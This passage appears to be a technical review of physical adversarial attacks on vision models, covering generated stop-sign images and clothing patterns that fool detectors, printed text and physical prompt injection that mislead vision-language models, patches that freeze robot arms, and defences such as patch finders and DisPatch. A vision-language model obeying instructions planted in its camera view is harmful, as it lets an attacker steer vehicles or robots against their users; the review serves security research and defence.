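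TriPatch's physical test, from April, covered only short distances. Yan, Hu and colleagues put a 24 cm × 24 cm patch on volunteers and photographed them from 0.5 m, 1 m and 1.5 m, at up to 30 degrees to either side. They call 1.5 m far range, but with the camera assumed earlier, the patch would still be 320 pixels wide at that distance, which is wider than a 60 cm poster would appear at 5 m.

AdvTiles, from August, tests much newer detectors, including YOLOv13 and YOLO26, but only digitally. A pattern made for YOLOv8 hid the wearer from YOLO26 in 63.2% of cases. The paper's physical test covered a full circle around the wearer. The clothes succeeded more than 90% of the time at most angles, while ordinary camouflage had almost no effect. The main paper doesn't name the detector used for this test.

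In its digital tests, the optimised pattern's lead over a random camouflage pattern shrank from 79 percentage points at 3 m to 29 at 9 m. The optimised pattern's success rate fell from 95.9% to 60.8%, while the random pattern's rose from 16.8% to 32.2%, presumably because smaller figures are harder to detect.

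## Generated images aimed at vision-language models and robots

An object detector can only choose from a fixed list of classes, but newer systems describe scenes in words or act in them. A vision-language model takes a picture and a question and writes an answer. Its image encoder converts the picture into lists of numbers that a language model processes together with the question. A vision-language-action model controls a robot. Given camera images and an instruction such as "put the bread in the basket", it outputs the robot arm's next movements, then repeats this with new images until the task ends.

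Researchers have used diffusion models to attack both vision-language models and robots. The attacks on vision-language models have mostly used legible words, while those on robots have used optimised pictures.

### Misleading words that suit the scene

*SceneTAP* (Cao, Xing and colleagues, 2024) adds a false answer to a photograph as written text. GPT-4o receives the photograph, a question about it and the correct answer. It chooses a plausible wrong answer and a surface where writing might appear, then writes a prompt for TextDiffuser, a diffusion model that draws the words into the photograph. In one example, the word "veggies" appears on the wall above an ice-cream freezer. No optimiser adjusts the diffusion model's latent. Six of the paper's eight authors also worked on MAGIC, in which language-model agents choose where to put a patch.

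The table shows how often GPT-4o was misled in digital tests. The rates without added text are above zero presumably because GPT-4o sometimes answers wrongly anyway.

| Type of question | No added text | Text in the centre | SceneTAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising objects | 0.2% | 6.4% | 7.8% |
| Colours and other attributes | 3.1% | 10.8% | 14.9% |
| Counting | 2.4% | 6.8% | 15.3% |
| Common sense | 6.6% | 26.0% | 39.0% |
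| Driving scenes | 47.1% | 50.9% | 73.4% |
| General questions | 35.6% | 39.8% | 52.4% |

SceneTAP raised the average attack success rate from 15.8% to 33.8% on GPT-4o, and from 26.0% to 56.6% on three open models. Misleading labels rarely made GPT-4o misname an object, but they had a large effect on its answers to questions about driving.

Cao and colleagues tested only four scenes physically. They printed the words for each scene, put them up in the planned places, took new photographs and showed these to four models. They report that the printed words misled various models, but they give no success rate and did not vary the distance, angle or light. The four cases show that the method can work in print, at least from nearly the view it was designed for.

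### Words that people can read too

In the detector attacks, the model's output differs from what people see in the picture. Legible text can mislead a model that reads it correctly, because the model treats the writing as evidence about the freezer's contents or as an instruction to follow, so the attack doesn't need non-robust features. It also can't be hidden from people in the same way. Passers-by can read the words, and the attacker can only hope that they take them for an ordinary notice.

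Attacks that use misleading text don't need a diffusion model either. *Not What You Asked For* (2026), which deals with household robots, cites a benchmark called SCAM in which misleading text lowered the accuracy of 99 vision-language models by an average of 26%. Text added by software had much the same effect as real handwriting. In SceneTAP, drawing the words with the diffusion model raised the success rate against one open model, LLaVA, but the diffusion model is mainly used to make the writing look natural. The evidence that the writing looks natural comes from GPT-4o, which scored SceneTAP's images between 4.7 and 6.1 out of 10 and images with text in the centre or margin no higher than 3.3. GPT-4o had also planned the attacks, and the researchers didn't ask people to rate the images.

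An attack can fail even when its text is legible. In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) showed a sign to a driving system based on GPT-4o, and the same word failed in one set of colours but worked in another. They optimised both the wording and the look of their signs over many images of a scene, and on a real robotic vehicle the success rate reached at least 87% in the best case. They argue that SceneTAP's text, designed for a single image, often fails when the scene or background changes. SceneTAP was tested in only four physical cases, which aren't enough to show whether they are right.

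### How far away the words still work

Ling, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision–Language Models*, measured the range of printed text much more thoroughly. They put written instructions on ordinary objects such as paper bags. A small vehicle sent its camera images to a vision-language model, which chose the vehicle's movements. An attack succeeded if the model's response contained the word specified in the printed instructions. Ten volunteers also rated the text's readability from 1 to 5. No diffusion model made these prints, but the results should apply to any legible text of similar size. The success rates below are averages over six models.

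| Condition | Attack success | Readability for people |
|---|---|---|
| 1 m away | 93% | 5 |
| 3 m away | 77% | 4 |
| 5 m away | 23% | 2 |
| Facing the camera | 92% | 5 |
| Turned by 45 degrees | 71% | 4 |
| Turned by 60 degrees | 15% | 3 |
| Daytime | 91% | 5 |
| Night | 86% | 3 |

Distance and angle affected the attack a lot, but darkness made little difference. Larger lettering would work from further away. Ling and colleagues call the attack highly robust to viewpoint, which is fair for angles up to 45 degrees but not at 60.

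People could read the text wherever the attack worked reliably, and they could still read it at angles where the models often failed to. At 60 degrees, volunteers found it moderately readable, but the attack mostly failed. In simulation, text rotated by 45 degrees within the image stayed perfectly readable to people, but the attack's success rates fell to between 34% and 65%.

All these models date from 2024 or earlier. Newer models may be better at ignoring stray instructions, but they may also be able to read them from further away. In simulation, Claude 3.5 Haiku resisted most attacks, and Ling and colleagues suspect this was because it was worse at reading text in images.

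### DURA: a picture that stops a robot arm

The attacks on robots contain no written message. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Han, Yao and colleagues, August 2026) presents DURA, which starts from an ordinary picture and, like BadPatch, works from a partly noised version of it. The paper describes no text prompt. As the diffusion model removes the noise, DURA steers the latent towards a picture that makes the robot perform a chosen action, such as staying still. It also pulls the latent back towards the original picture so that the result looks natural.

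An attacker who has the robot model's weights can calculate the changes directly. Without the weights, the program tries many variations and checks which ones bring the robot's output closer to the target. By default, this takes 2,048 queries for each of 100 updates, or about 205,000 per patch, so the attacker would need extensive access to the same model.

The main tests used LIBERO, a collection of simulated tasks for a robot arm. The table shows the share of runs in which the arm failed its task, for two vision-language-action models.

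| Patch in view | OpenVLA | π0-FAST |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.5% | 14.5% |
| Ordinary picture | 39.5% | 20.8% |
| DURA, made without the weights | 86.0% | 100% |
| DURA, made with the weights | 100% | 100% |

The paper also reports "physical" success rates of 79.3% and 100% for OpenVLA, but these come from the simulator too. "Physical" here means that the researchers made the patches with a version of OpenVLA trained on recordings of real robots.

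On some tasks, an ordinary picture causes much of the failure. On the set of long tasks, OpenVLA failed 67% of the time with an ordinary picture and 80% with a DURA patch made without the model's weights. The patches' effect is clearer in the share of steps in which the arm did what the attacker wanted. That share was 25% with no patch, 67% with patches made without the weights and 82% with patches made with them.

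In the physical test, the team printed a patch and placed it in view of a fixed camera while a Franka robot arm tried to put a slice of bread in a basket. The arm stopped when the patch appeared, resumed when someone removed it and stopped again when it returned, which makes a coincidence unlikely. But the paper gives no success rate for the real arm, covers only this one task with it and mentions no comparison with an ordinary printed image.

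Han and colleagues tested changes to the image file, but didn't measure the effect of moving the camera or changing the light. Even heavy JPEG compression left failure rates of 90% for OpenVLA and 100% for π0-FAST. Their test of patch size is more relevant to distance. In simulation, patches covering 5% of the image caused failure 99% of the time and those covering 2% caused it 77% of the time, but at 1% or less the effect was modest. A patch that covers 5% would cover only about 1% if the camera were 2.2 times as far away.

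### DMT-Attack: a texture found by trial runs

*DMT-Attack* (Xia, Wang and colleagues, November 2026) uses Stable Diffusion 2.1 to generate a texture for an object such as a tablecloth. A text prompt describes the texture and stays fixed while a search varies the starting noise. The search tests candidates on a simulated robot and learns which kinds of noise produce disruptive textures. It needs no gradients from the robot's model, but it does use the model's attention maps. The paper doesn't compare prompts, so it is unclear how much the wording matters.

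All the results are from simulation, and the researchers didn't print any of the textures. They kept the camera fixed and put every texture in the same upper-left region of the image, so the results don't show whether the textures work from other camera positions. The researchers also didn't test changes in lighting.

The headline attack success rate counts only tasks that the robot completed when that region showed a plain colour. Of these, it failed 57.9% with DMT-Attack's textures, 44.7% with the best older patch and 19.7% with random natural-looking textures. The 19.7% exaggerates the harm done by random textures, because a robot that sometimes fails by chance will fail some tasks it completed before, and the rate leaves out those it had failed but now completes. Overall completion rates avoid this problem, and average 84% with a plain colour, 79% with random textures and 40% with DMT-Attack,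 so the search accounts for nearly all of the drop.

The attack's success rate varied widely. On the model π0.5, it was 21% in one set of tasks and 69% in another. On OpenVLA-OFT, it reached 100% in one set, based on 18 runs. When the researchers chose textures on some tasks and tested them on others, the rate on π0.5 was 34.7%, only five percentage points above that of the best older patch.

### When the camera moves

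The best evidence on camera position comes from *Tex3D* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026), which doesn't use a diffusion model. It compared flat patches with patterns that cover the object a robot has to pick up. In simulation, flat patches made the robot fail 100% of the time under the original conditions, but 67% of the time when the camera angle changed. The patterns made it fail 81% to 88% of the time across changes in camera angle, object rotation and object position.

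They then tested a real Franka arm on 3D-printed objects, running 100 trials per task with the objects shifted from their usual positions. The robot failed 41% to 51% of the time with flat patches, 50% to 57% with flat patches made using expectation over transformation, and about 67% with patterned objects. DURA's patches are flat, so they could become less effective in a similar way. They varied geometry but not lighting in these comparisons.

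### What changes when the model acts

A researcher can film a poster once and run any number of detectors on the video, because the attack doesn't change what the camera recorded. A robot, however, works in a closed loop, in which each action changes the next image, so an attack that alters one movement also alters the views in which the attack has to work afterwards.

Good results on recorded images are weak evidence that an attack will control a robot. In *Enhancing Visual Task-Redirection Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models via Closed-Loop Optimization*, Ye, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried to make a robot complete a different task from the one its user had requested. In one scene, three image alterations optimised on recorded frames reproduced the desired movements on those frames more accurately than the team's own method did. All three failed when the robot moved, because it reached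 positions that weren't in the recording. The team's method succeeded; it repeatedly ran the robot under attack and used the positions it reached.

Small errors can also add up. If an attack had a 1% chance of causing an unrecoverable mistake at each of 200 independent decisions, the task would fail 87% of the time, even though the attack would look harmless on almost any single image. Real robots differ somewhat, because they can correct some mistakes and because some moments matter more than others. For example, a robot that misses its grasp can't place the object. Chen and colleagues gave more weight to moments when the view changed abruptly, such as the grasp, which raised the failure rate from 82% to 88%.

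Redirecting a robot is harder than making it fail, because the robot has to get through every stage of the attacker's task, while a single bad mistake can ruin the task it was given.

A robot's movements can also bring its camera closer to the attack. *RefCloth* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) simulated a robot with one fixed camera and another on its wrist, and a tablecloth with a pattern made without a diffusion model. When the task was to put an object in a basket, π0.5 succeeded 98% of the time with a plain cloth. Success fell to 88% when the pattern was visible only to the fixed camera, 75% when it was visible only to the wrist camera, and 34% when it was visible to both. The last drop is much larger than the other two combined. The cloth typically filled about 34% of the wrist camera's image, compared with 12% of the fixed camera's.

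Something similar happens with the text that Ling and colleagues used. A sign looks larger as a vehicle drives towards it, so an instruction that fails at 5 m may work at 2 m. As with the simulated car that stopped for DiffSign's signs, the outcome depends on the vehicle's whole approach to the sign.

Freezing a robot may be the easiest effect to sustain. Once the arm stops, the camera's view barely changes, so the patch only has to keep working in a view where it has already worked. DURA's demonstration on the real arm is therefore weaker evidence that a printed patch could steer a robot through a long series of movements.

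## How robustness is measured, and whether it comes from the generator

Several teams have tested the kind of image Sato and colleagues introduced, in which a prompt alone changes how a stop sign looks. The teams reported success rates from 15% to 88%.

| Test | Success rate | YOLOv5 alone |
|---|---|---|
| Sato and colleagues: whole image files, text altered | 88% of images | 78% |
| Sato and colleagues: prints shown to a Tesla | 8 of 11 prints (73%) | – |
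| *MAGIC*: pasted at random positions in six street photographs, text or pattern altered | about 40–50% of images | 38–49% |
| Ji and colleagues: prints photographed from up to 70 degrees to either side | 28.37% of photographs | 15% |
| Ma and colleagues: pasted into photographs after random resizing and rotation, no word "STOP" | 15.3% of composites | 8% |
| Ma and colleagues: the same, with the word "STOP" | 45.8% of composites | 40% |

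The last column shows results for YOLOv5 because it is the only detector that all these teams ran. Using one detector removes most of the differences due to detector choice, although YOLOv5 comes in several sizes, so the teams may not have tested identical networks. The rates in this column still differ by a factor of nine.

### Generator, street and lettering

The 88% is the result for DeepFloyd IF, the most effective of the three generators in the original study. With altered text, YOLOv5 found a stop sign in 78% of DeepFloyd IF's images, 56% of Stable Diffusion 2's and 32% of DALL-E 2's. Xing and colleagues took their test images from the public dataset. They don't name the generator for this comparison, but it was probably Stable Diffusion 2, which they also used to generate their own patches. YOLOv5's detection rate for the altered-text images averaged 42% across the six street photographs.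 If those images came from Stable Diffusion 2, the difference in generator accounts for 22 of the 36 percentage points between 78% and 42%, and shrinking the images and placing them in a street accounts for the other 14.

The loss depends heavily on which cue the prompt changes. These are YOLOv5's rates, at a threshold of 0.5 in both tests:

| Cue altered | Whole file (Stable Diffusion 2) | Average over six street photographs |
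|---|---|---|
| Text | 56% | 42% |
| Pattern | 48% | 44% |
| Colour | 40% | 10% |
| Shape | 24% | 16% |
| All four | 6% | 5% |

Signs of the wrong colour lost three-quarters of their detections, and signs with a changed pattern lost almost none. Someone who tested only blue stop signs would conclude that the effect barely survives in a street. Leaving colour out of the comparison, as the "about 40–50%" in the first table does, makes these images look sturdier than they are as a group. (One average for altered patterns was only 33%, because YOLOv10 scored 3% in that scene, against 28% to 36% in the other five. It may be a misprint for 30%.)

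Lettering probably explains much of the gap between those rates and the 15.3% that Ma and colleagues found. They sorted their prompt-only images by whether the word STOP was visible, and Xing and colleagues did not. The street test probably included many images with a legible STOP, because a prompt for a painted pattern doesn't call for changing the word, and a prompt for different lettering may fail to change it. The test's 42% on YOLOv5 is close to the 40% for images with the word. But the word itself may not matter most, because images with a legible STOP may also show a better stop sign in other ways, and sorting the images afterwards can't separate the two effects.

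Results also depend on the detector's confidence threshold. In the first street scene, raising it from 0.5 to 0.8 cut the average detection rate across three detectors from 44% to 29% for altered text, from 23% to 12% for altered colour and from 19% to 6% for altered shape. Ji and colleagues ran their detectors at default settings and don't state the threshold. Some detection software defaults to a threshold below 0.5. If theirs did, their 28% is probably higher than it would have been at 0.5.

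The choice of detectors can matter more than all of this. In the same set of roadside photographs, RT-DETR found a stop sign 56% of the time, compared with 8% for YOLOv3. An average over five detectors depends on which five a team used, and it doesn't give the probability of fooling any particular car.

### Which angles count

If a patch always works within 30 degrees of head-on and never beyond that, its score depends entirely on where the tester puts the camera.

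| Views, all weighted equally | Score |
|---|---|
| Every angle from 90 degrees on one side to 90 on the other | 33% |
| Every ten degrees, up to 70 on either side | 7 of 15 (47%) |
| The nine angles used to train AngleRoCL's learned word | 5 of 9 (56%) |
| Every metre of a car's approach from 30 m to 5 m, poster 4 m to the side and facing the traffic | 92% |
| The same approach, poster on a wall parallel to the road | 0% |

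The first two rows give the ranges Ji and colleagues used on screen and in print, so their digital and printed scores aren't directly comparable even for identical patches. The fourth row follows from the geometry. The car is within 30 degrees of head-on for the first 23.1 of the 25 metres, until it is 6.9 m away. On the wall, the angle never falls below 51 degrees.

Averaging the success rate over all angles is a fair way to compare two patches when nobody knows where they will hang, but the average is a poor predictor of how well a particular poster will work. Reporting the success rate at each angle would let readers weight the angles to suit their own setting, and testers who have photographed every angle already have the data.

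### Eleven prints and 375 photographs

Eight successes in eleven tries are compatible with a wide range of true rates. The Wilson interval gives that range for $n$ independent trials with an observed success rate $\hat{p}$:

$$\frac{\hat{p} + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \;\pm\; z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

For 95% confidence, $z = 1.96$. With $n = 11$ and $\hat{p} = 8/11$, the formula gives $0.668 \pm 0.234$, or about 43% to 90%. The Tesla result is therefore consistent with an attack that works slightly less than half the time and with one that works about 90% of the time. The interval accounts only for chance. Sato and colleagues picked the eleven images by their detector scores, so the interval applies to images picked in the same way, not to an average image from the same prompts.

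Ji and colleagues took 375 photographs per method, but these show only 25 patches, and more photographs of the same patch add less information than photographs of new ones. If all 375 were independent, a measured success rate of 28% on one detector would imply a true rate between about 24% and 33%. In the extreme case, where each patch works from every angle or from none, there are only 25 independent trials, and the interval widens to about 15% to 48%. The actual uncertainty is somewhere between these two cases. When Ji and colleagues repeated the test at the main site with ten patches, the average for plain prompts was 24.67%, and at two other sites it was 18.67% and 28.27%.

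The 15.3% and 45.8% figures each come from 1,000 composites, but Ma and colleagues don't report how many different generated images they used. If they used only a few, the figures are precise for those images but weak evidence about new ones. They also list YOLOv5 as the surrogate detector for the prompt-only images, but don't explain what a surrogate does when only a prompt shapes the image. They may have used it to choose images, but they can't have been very selective, since YOLOv5 found a stop sign in just 8% of the composites without the word.

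### From frames to a remembered sign

You can't tell what a car will do from an attack's success rate over frames. When Wang and colleagues tested three published hiding attacks on production cars, nearly all of them failed.

Researchers drove each of the four cars towards an altered stop sign or 25 mph speed-limit sign, starting about 50 m away, on the roof of a car park in bright sun. The cars detected every unaltered sign in every run. The original papers had reported that the three attacks transferred to other detectors 19%, 46% and 90% of the time. The attack with the 90% rate fooled none of the cars. The attack with the 19% rate, when made against Faster R-CNN, hid a stop sign from one car in all three runs. The published transfer rates therefore did not predict which attack would work.

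Each combination had only three runs, and by the Wilson formula, zero successes in three runs is compatible with a true success rate of up to 56%. The failure of 28 of the 30 combinations in every run is much stronger evidence than the result for any one combination. The cars were also moving at only 5 mph, so the approach took more than 20 seconds. This gave the software many more chances to detect a sign than it would have at normal speed, which makes hiding the sign harder.

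Three of the cars kept a detected sign in memory until they had driven past its position, however long that took, whereas ordinary object tracking carries a detection forward for about three seconds at most. These cars also displayed a speed limit only after passing the sign, when the new limit begins to apply. A person watching the dashboard can see that the car recognised a sign, but not when or in how many frames.

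To estimate the effect of such a memory without buying cars, Wang and colleagues divide the approach into stretches just long enough for the car to memorise a sign. If $p_j$ is the attack's success rate over frames in stretch $j$, and there are $m$ stretches, then

$$P_{\text{hide}} = \prod_{j=1}^{m} p_j, \qquad P_{\text{appear}} = 1 - \prod_{j=1}^{m} (1 - p_j)$$

A hiding attack has to work in every stretch, while an appearing attack has to work in only one. If both have the same success rates over frames, the appearing attack therefore always does at least as well. For example, with a 50% success rate in each of five stretches, a false sign appears on the display 97% of the time, but a real one stays hidden only 3% of the time.

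Wang and colleagues remade and printed the three hiding attacks, then tested them on the detectors they were designed for. The attack by Eykholt and colleagues worked in 56.8% of frames, but the formula puts its success rate against a car with a memory at 6.6%. The rate fell from 47.5% to 5.2% for the attack in *Fooling the Eyes of Autonomous Vehicles*, and from 87.1% to 45.1% for the one by Zhao and colleagues. Most of the drop comes from a single range of distances where an attack is weak. Eykholt and colleagues' attack, for example, worked in only 10% of frames between 5 and 10 m.

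Zhao and colleagues also made an appearing attack, which uses a false sign. It looked weaker than their hiding attack when measured frame by frame, but the formula gives it the higher estimate, 87.6%. Averaged over six detectors not used to make the attacks, the estimate is 64.2% for the appearing attack and 12.4% for the hiding attack. The memory therefore favours appearing attacks, and most of the generated stop signs are attacks of this kind.

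These estimates are less precise than they look because the formulas treat the stretches as independent. A poster that fails in one stretch will often fail in the next for the same reason, such as glare. If an attack always succeeded in every stretch or failed in every stretch, its overall success rate would equal its rate in a single stretch, for both hiding and appearing attacks.

The result also depends on how long a car must detect a sign before storing it in memory. One second was enough in the tests on real cars, so the true minimum could be anything below that. Wang and colleagues averaged over values from 0.05 to 1 second. Suppose a false sign works in 10% of frames at every distance, and a car covers the last 30 m at 30 mph. The formula gives a 21% chance that the car stores the sign if it needs a full second, and a 99% chance if 0.05 seconds is enough.

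Ma and colleagues use this argument for DiffSign, writing that their outdoor results amount to 100% success at the system level, even at night, when the false stop sign worked in under half of the frames. The formula does give 100% if the attack never fails in one stretch. In their sunny footage, all seven detectors reported a stop sign in every frame within 5 m. YOLOv4 and Faster R-CNN are therefore equally vulnerable by this measure, although the sign fooled YOLOv4 in 64% of frames overall and Faster R-CNN in all of them.

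Whether late recognition matters depends on the sign. A speed limit takes effect after the car passes it, so a false one can still affect the car even if it is recognised at the last moment. For a stop sign, the car has to brake before reaching it. At 50 km/h, a car covers 5 m in about a third of a second and needs about 14 m to stop when braking hard (at 7 m/s²). A false stop sign recognised at 5 m might appear on the display and perhaps cause a jolt, but it couldn't stop the car at the sign. The distance at which the car first recognises the sign is more informative here than the success rate over frames or the formula.

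No such distance is available for images made by prompt alone, because no test in the first table breaks down their results by distance along an approach. The Tesla test is the only one that measured a whole system, so its 73% can't be compared with a rate over frames.

### What a comparable test would report

Most of these differences would disappear if testers reported a few more things, most importantly how they chose the images. A team could print one set drawn at random from everything a prompt produced, and another set of the best images after a fixed number of attempts. The random set would show what the generator does by itself, and the selected set would show what a patient attacker could achieve. About 96 prints would be enough to estimate a rate near 50% to within ten percentage points. Printing that many is affordable, since Ji and colleagues used ordinary A4 paper.

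Distances are easiest to compare by the width of the print in camera pixels, which depends on the distance, the poster's size and the lens. Ji and colleagues pasted patches that were about 150 pixels wide when seen from the front. Ma and colleagues pasted patches 60 to 150 pixels wide, the width of a 60 cm poster at 8 to 20 m with the camera assumed earlier. Prompt-only images could do much worse at 40 pixels, the width of the same poster at 30 m.

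Every position also needs controls. A genuine stop sign shows how often the detector would find a sign there, and a plain generated one shows how much altering the cues reduces detection. A sign altered by hand in the same way, such as a stop sign painted blue, would reveal the most about the generator's role. An ordinary poster of the same size would show whether a detector reports stop signs too readily.

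The results should list each print separately, with the detector's score in each photograph, so that others can apply a different threshold or weight the angles differently. Tests on a car should report the distance at which it first detects the sign and whether it changes speed. People should judge the same prints that the detectors saw. None of the tests in the table measured both detection and human recognition on the same prints.

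### A weak effect can be robust

Later papers have cited Sato and colleagues on physical robustness with more confidence than the original test can support. Ma and colleagues credit them with finding that pictures from text-to-image models "inherently possess strong physical-world robustness", and Xing and colleagues credit them with showing much the same thing. The physical evidence in the original paper is the eleven selected prints, and Sato and colleagues remark that the attacks held up less well at different distances.

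How often a generated image misleads a detector is a separate question from how much of that effect survives printing and a change of view. The initial strength of the effect doesn't determine how much survives, so even a strong effect can disappear entirely. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio's destruction rate measures survival only among images that had worked as files. No one has published that figure for prompt-only stop signs.

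The closest substitute is a test by Ji and colleagues of similar patches on screen and on paper. Patches from plain prompts scored 23.79% on screen over the full 180 degrees. If none worked beyond 70 degrees, that would equal about 31% over the narrower range used in the printed test. The printed patches scored 28.37%, so on average they seem to have lost little or nothing in print. Patches from MAGIC's prompts did slightly worse on paper than on screen, scoring 22.72% in print compared with an equivalent on-screen score of between 26% and 34%.

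This supports the claim, although the printed patches were a chosen subset. The average also combines large changes in both directions. RT-DETR's rate for the plain prompts rose from 32% on screen to 56% in print, while YOLOv5's fell from 22% to 15%. Differences between scenes may explain this, since the digital average for the same patches ranged from 13% to 36% across six street photographs, and the main printed test used only one roadside.

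*MAGIC*'s supplement reports the opposite, with prompt-only images becoming much less effective in the physical world. The way its researchers chose the images could explain much of this drop. For each type of prompt, they picked one patch that was effective as a file. Some of those patches will have worked partly by luck, and because all of them started as successes, their success rate could only stay the same or fall.

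### What the generator might contribute

The usual explanation for robustness is that generated images mislead through large visible features, which survive printing and distance better than fine pixel patterns. Ji and colleagues' distance test fits this explanation better for some signs than for others. When the patch shrank from about 30% of the picture to about 5%, roughly a 2.4-fold increase in distance, the success rate over angles fell from 72% to 66% for signs with both text and pattern altered, but from 59% to 28% for signs with both shape and pattern altered.

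So the images that still worked at a distance were the ones that kept the right outline. Their robustness seems to come more from ordinary resemblance to a stop sign than from a special property of generated pictures, so any picture of a red octagon should have it, including a painted one. Making an image more robust may also make the vision model and people less likely to disagree about it, because people recognise the sign partly by the features that survive at long range.

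Comparisons with pixel optimisation give better evidence that the generator contributes to robustness. Ji and colleagues' pixel-optimised patches overfitted to their training angles and detector. In Ma and colleagues' digital test, Zhao and colleagues' false sign, also pixel-optimised, overfitted to its surrogate model. Images optimised through a generator transferred much better, so the generator seems to limit overfitting.

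That claim is narrower than inherent robustness because it concerns only attacks optimised through a generator. It would hold even if prompts alone produced weak attacks. The pixel attacks in these comparisons were also not the strongest possible. One was optimised on only nine fixed views, and the other was presented at a conference in 2019.

Ma and colleagues also argue that generated images need less expectation over transformation. They infer this from DiffSign running faster than two pixel attacks, but running time depends on other things too, such as the number of steps and how efficient the code is. They don't report how many simulated views each method used, or how well DiffSign's printed images would work with fewer views.

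DiffSign's success outdoors can't show whether its robustness comes from the generator or from the simulated views. The paper's ablation removed the detection loss, the box filter and the similarity loss, but kept the views. The direct test would be to remove the views and print the result.

The ablation shows that most of the attack's strength comes from the optimiser. Without the detection loss, the success rate for stop signs fell from 82.2% to 0.9%. Prompt-only images without the word STOP are a fairer baseline, but their success rate was still only 8.3%. Both tests were digital, so these figures don't measure whether the images still work when printed.

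The generator probably helps an optimised attack to generalise, and bold visible features probably help any attack to survive printing. There is little evidence that a text-to-image model adds any robustness beyond this. Ma and colleagues write that the mechanisms behind the robustness and transfer of their attack "remain poorly understood".

### Older generators and newer detectors

The stop-sign results come mostly from old generators. Ji and colleagues used Stable Diffusion 1.5, Xing and colleagues used version 2, and Ma and colleagues used version 2.1, all released in 2022. In 2026, Jia and colleagues used a newer generator, Z-Image, but they made pictures of animals and tested them only as digital files.

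A newer generator could change the results in either direction. If it follows prompts more exactly, a "blue stop sign" will be completely blue, and the generator will accidentally leave fewer of the cues that detectors rely on. But a model that draws better may also produce a more convincing octagon and post around the one feature the prompt changes. In the original study, DeepFloyd IF wrote text most accurately and also misled detectors most often.

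Newer detectors haven't been consistently harder to fool. YOLOv10 resisted the altered-text images better than YOLOv5 in all six street scenes, but Ji and colleagues' prints from plain prompts fooled it more often (22% against 15%). In Ma and colleagues' test, YOLO11 reported a stop sign slightly more often than YOLOv5, both with and without the word STOP.

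## Defences, and what controllable generation gives defenders

Many defences against adversarial patches look for patterns that resemble coloured noise, because most early patches looked like that. A ghost painted on a sign or a dog on a shirt stands out much less. Other defences redraw the image, compare what the camera captures with another source of information, or retrain the detector, but few teams have tested these on images from text-to-image models.

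### Finding and removing the patch

A patch finder searches the camera image for patches and covers them before the object detector runs. Ma and colleagues tested three patch finders on DiffSign's images. NAPGuard is an object detector trained to draw boxes around patches. SAC marks suspicious pixels and masks them. NutNet uses a generative model to find parts of the image that differ from clean pictures.

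| Patch finder | DiffSign's success rate | Genuine signs still detected |
|---|---|---|
| NAPGuard | 83% | 97% |
| SAC | 58% | – |
| NutNet | 44% | 4% |

NAPGuard probably had no effect, since DiffSign fooled YOLOv5 82% of the time in the main digital test without any defence. NutNet cut the success rate by about half, but it made the detector miss nearly every real sign. With NutNet, the detector was about eleven times as likely to report a false sign as a real one.

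Ma and colleagues think DiffSign's images look so much like ordinary ones that a patch finder masks both or keeps both. This probably also happens because a real traffic sign is a flat, brightly coloured print, much like a patch, so a defence that removes patches will remove real signs too.

NutNet does far better at protecting person detectors. In *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025), some of whom also worked on DiffSign, compared 11 defences using 13 attacks and 11 detectors. In their main test, which used patches that hide people, average precision was 30.7% without a defence, 76.5% with NutNet, 75.9% with NAPGuard and 60.9% with SAC. A fourth patch finder, PAD, reached 76.1% but took about 30 seconds per image. NutNet also did not reduce average precision on clean pedestrian photographs. In *DISPATCH*, a separate team, Ma, Aldeen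 and colleagues (2025), measured 94.3% with NutNet and 93.9% without it.

### Natural patches and patch finders

Zheng and colleagues included patches made with the diffusion-model method from *Diffusion to Confusion* (Lin, Chu and colleagues, 2023). The table compares these with T-SEA's garish pixel patterns. It shows the average precision for detecting people after each defence, so higher numbers are better for the defender.

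| Defence | T-SEA | Diffusion-made patches |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.6% | 71.2% |
| SAC | 48.8% | 71.4% |
| DIFFender | 47.6% | 72.1% |
| Adyolo | 56.3% | 72.2% |
| NutNet | 68.0% | 81.3% |
| PAD | 73.6% | 84.6% |
| NAPGuard | 79.2% | 74.0% |

Four of the six defences barely helped against the diffusion-made patches. These patches did less damage to begin with, so there was less to repair. But PAD's result shows that a defence could recover at least 13 percentage points, and NAPGuard recovered fewer than three.

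Even so, T-SEA remained the stronger attack with every defence except NAPGuard. An attacker who cared only about fooling the detector would usually still choose T-SEA's garish pattern. The natural look gets a patch past most patch finders, but its main benefit is that people are less likely to notice the patch.

Zheng and colleagues found about the same amount of fine detail in natural and garish patches. Researchers had often assumed that patch finders rely on fine detail and that natural patches lack it. The team then compared the overall statistics of the two sets using the Fréchet Inception Distance, and found that the garish patches were similar to one another but the natural ones were further away. A patch finder trained mostly on garish patches has therefore had few training examples that resemble natural ones.

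Patches of any kind are harder to detect at a distance. *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (2025) tested PAD and NAPGuard on high-resolution driving photographs, where people and their patches are small. NAPGuard's average precision at locating patches was about half its value on pedestrian photographs. PAD often missed the patch or mistook a background building for one. These patches were optimised against YOLOv2, so the results are not specific evidence about generated patches.

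Zheng and colleagues also photographed 30 kinds of printed patch at 3, 6 and 9 m. Most defences that had worked well on image files also worked well on these photographs. The exception was PAD, which tended to misidentify people as patches and remove them from the image.

### Filtering or redrawing the whole image

Input filters are meant to destroy an adversarial pattern without having to find it, by slightly changing the whole image. Ma and colleagues tried five on DiffSign: JPEG compression, median blur, added noise, non-local means smoothing, and fewer brightness levels. At high strength, all except the reduction in brightness levels partly suppressed the attack. They give the rates only in a graph, and judge the filters inadequate for practical use because too many attacks still succeeded. Such filters mostly remove fine detail, so this result fits the earlier evidence that large shapes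 and areas of colour survive without it. *Detect and Suppress* (2026) also describes compression and blur as limited protection for robots. Its method instead changes the robot model's internal calculations when a patch is present.

DisPatch, the defence proposed by Ma, Aldeen and colleagues, uses a diffusion model to redraw the image:

1. The program divides the image into a checkerboard of 32 by 32 squares, hides every second square and has the diffusion model fill the gaps from their surroundings. It then repeats this with the other squares.
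2. It joins the filled-in squares into a complete new image.
3. It measures how much each pixel has changed and sorts the pixels into two groups, one with small changes and one with large changes.
4. It keeps the original pixels in the first group and uses the redrawn ones in the second.

The image passed to the detector is

$$\hat{I} = A \odot \tilde{I} + (1 - A) \odot I$$

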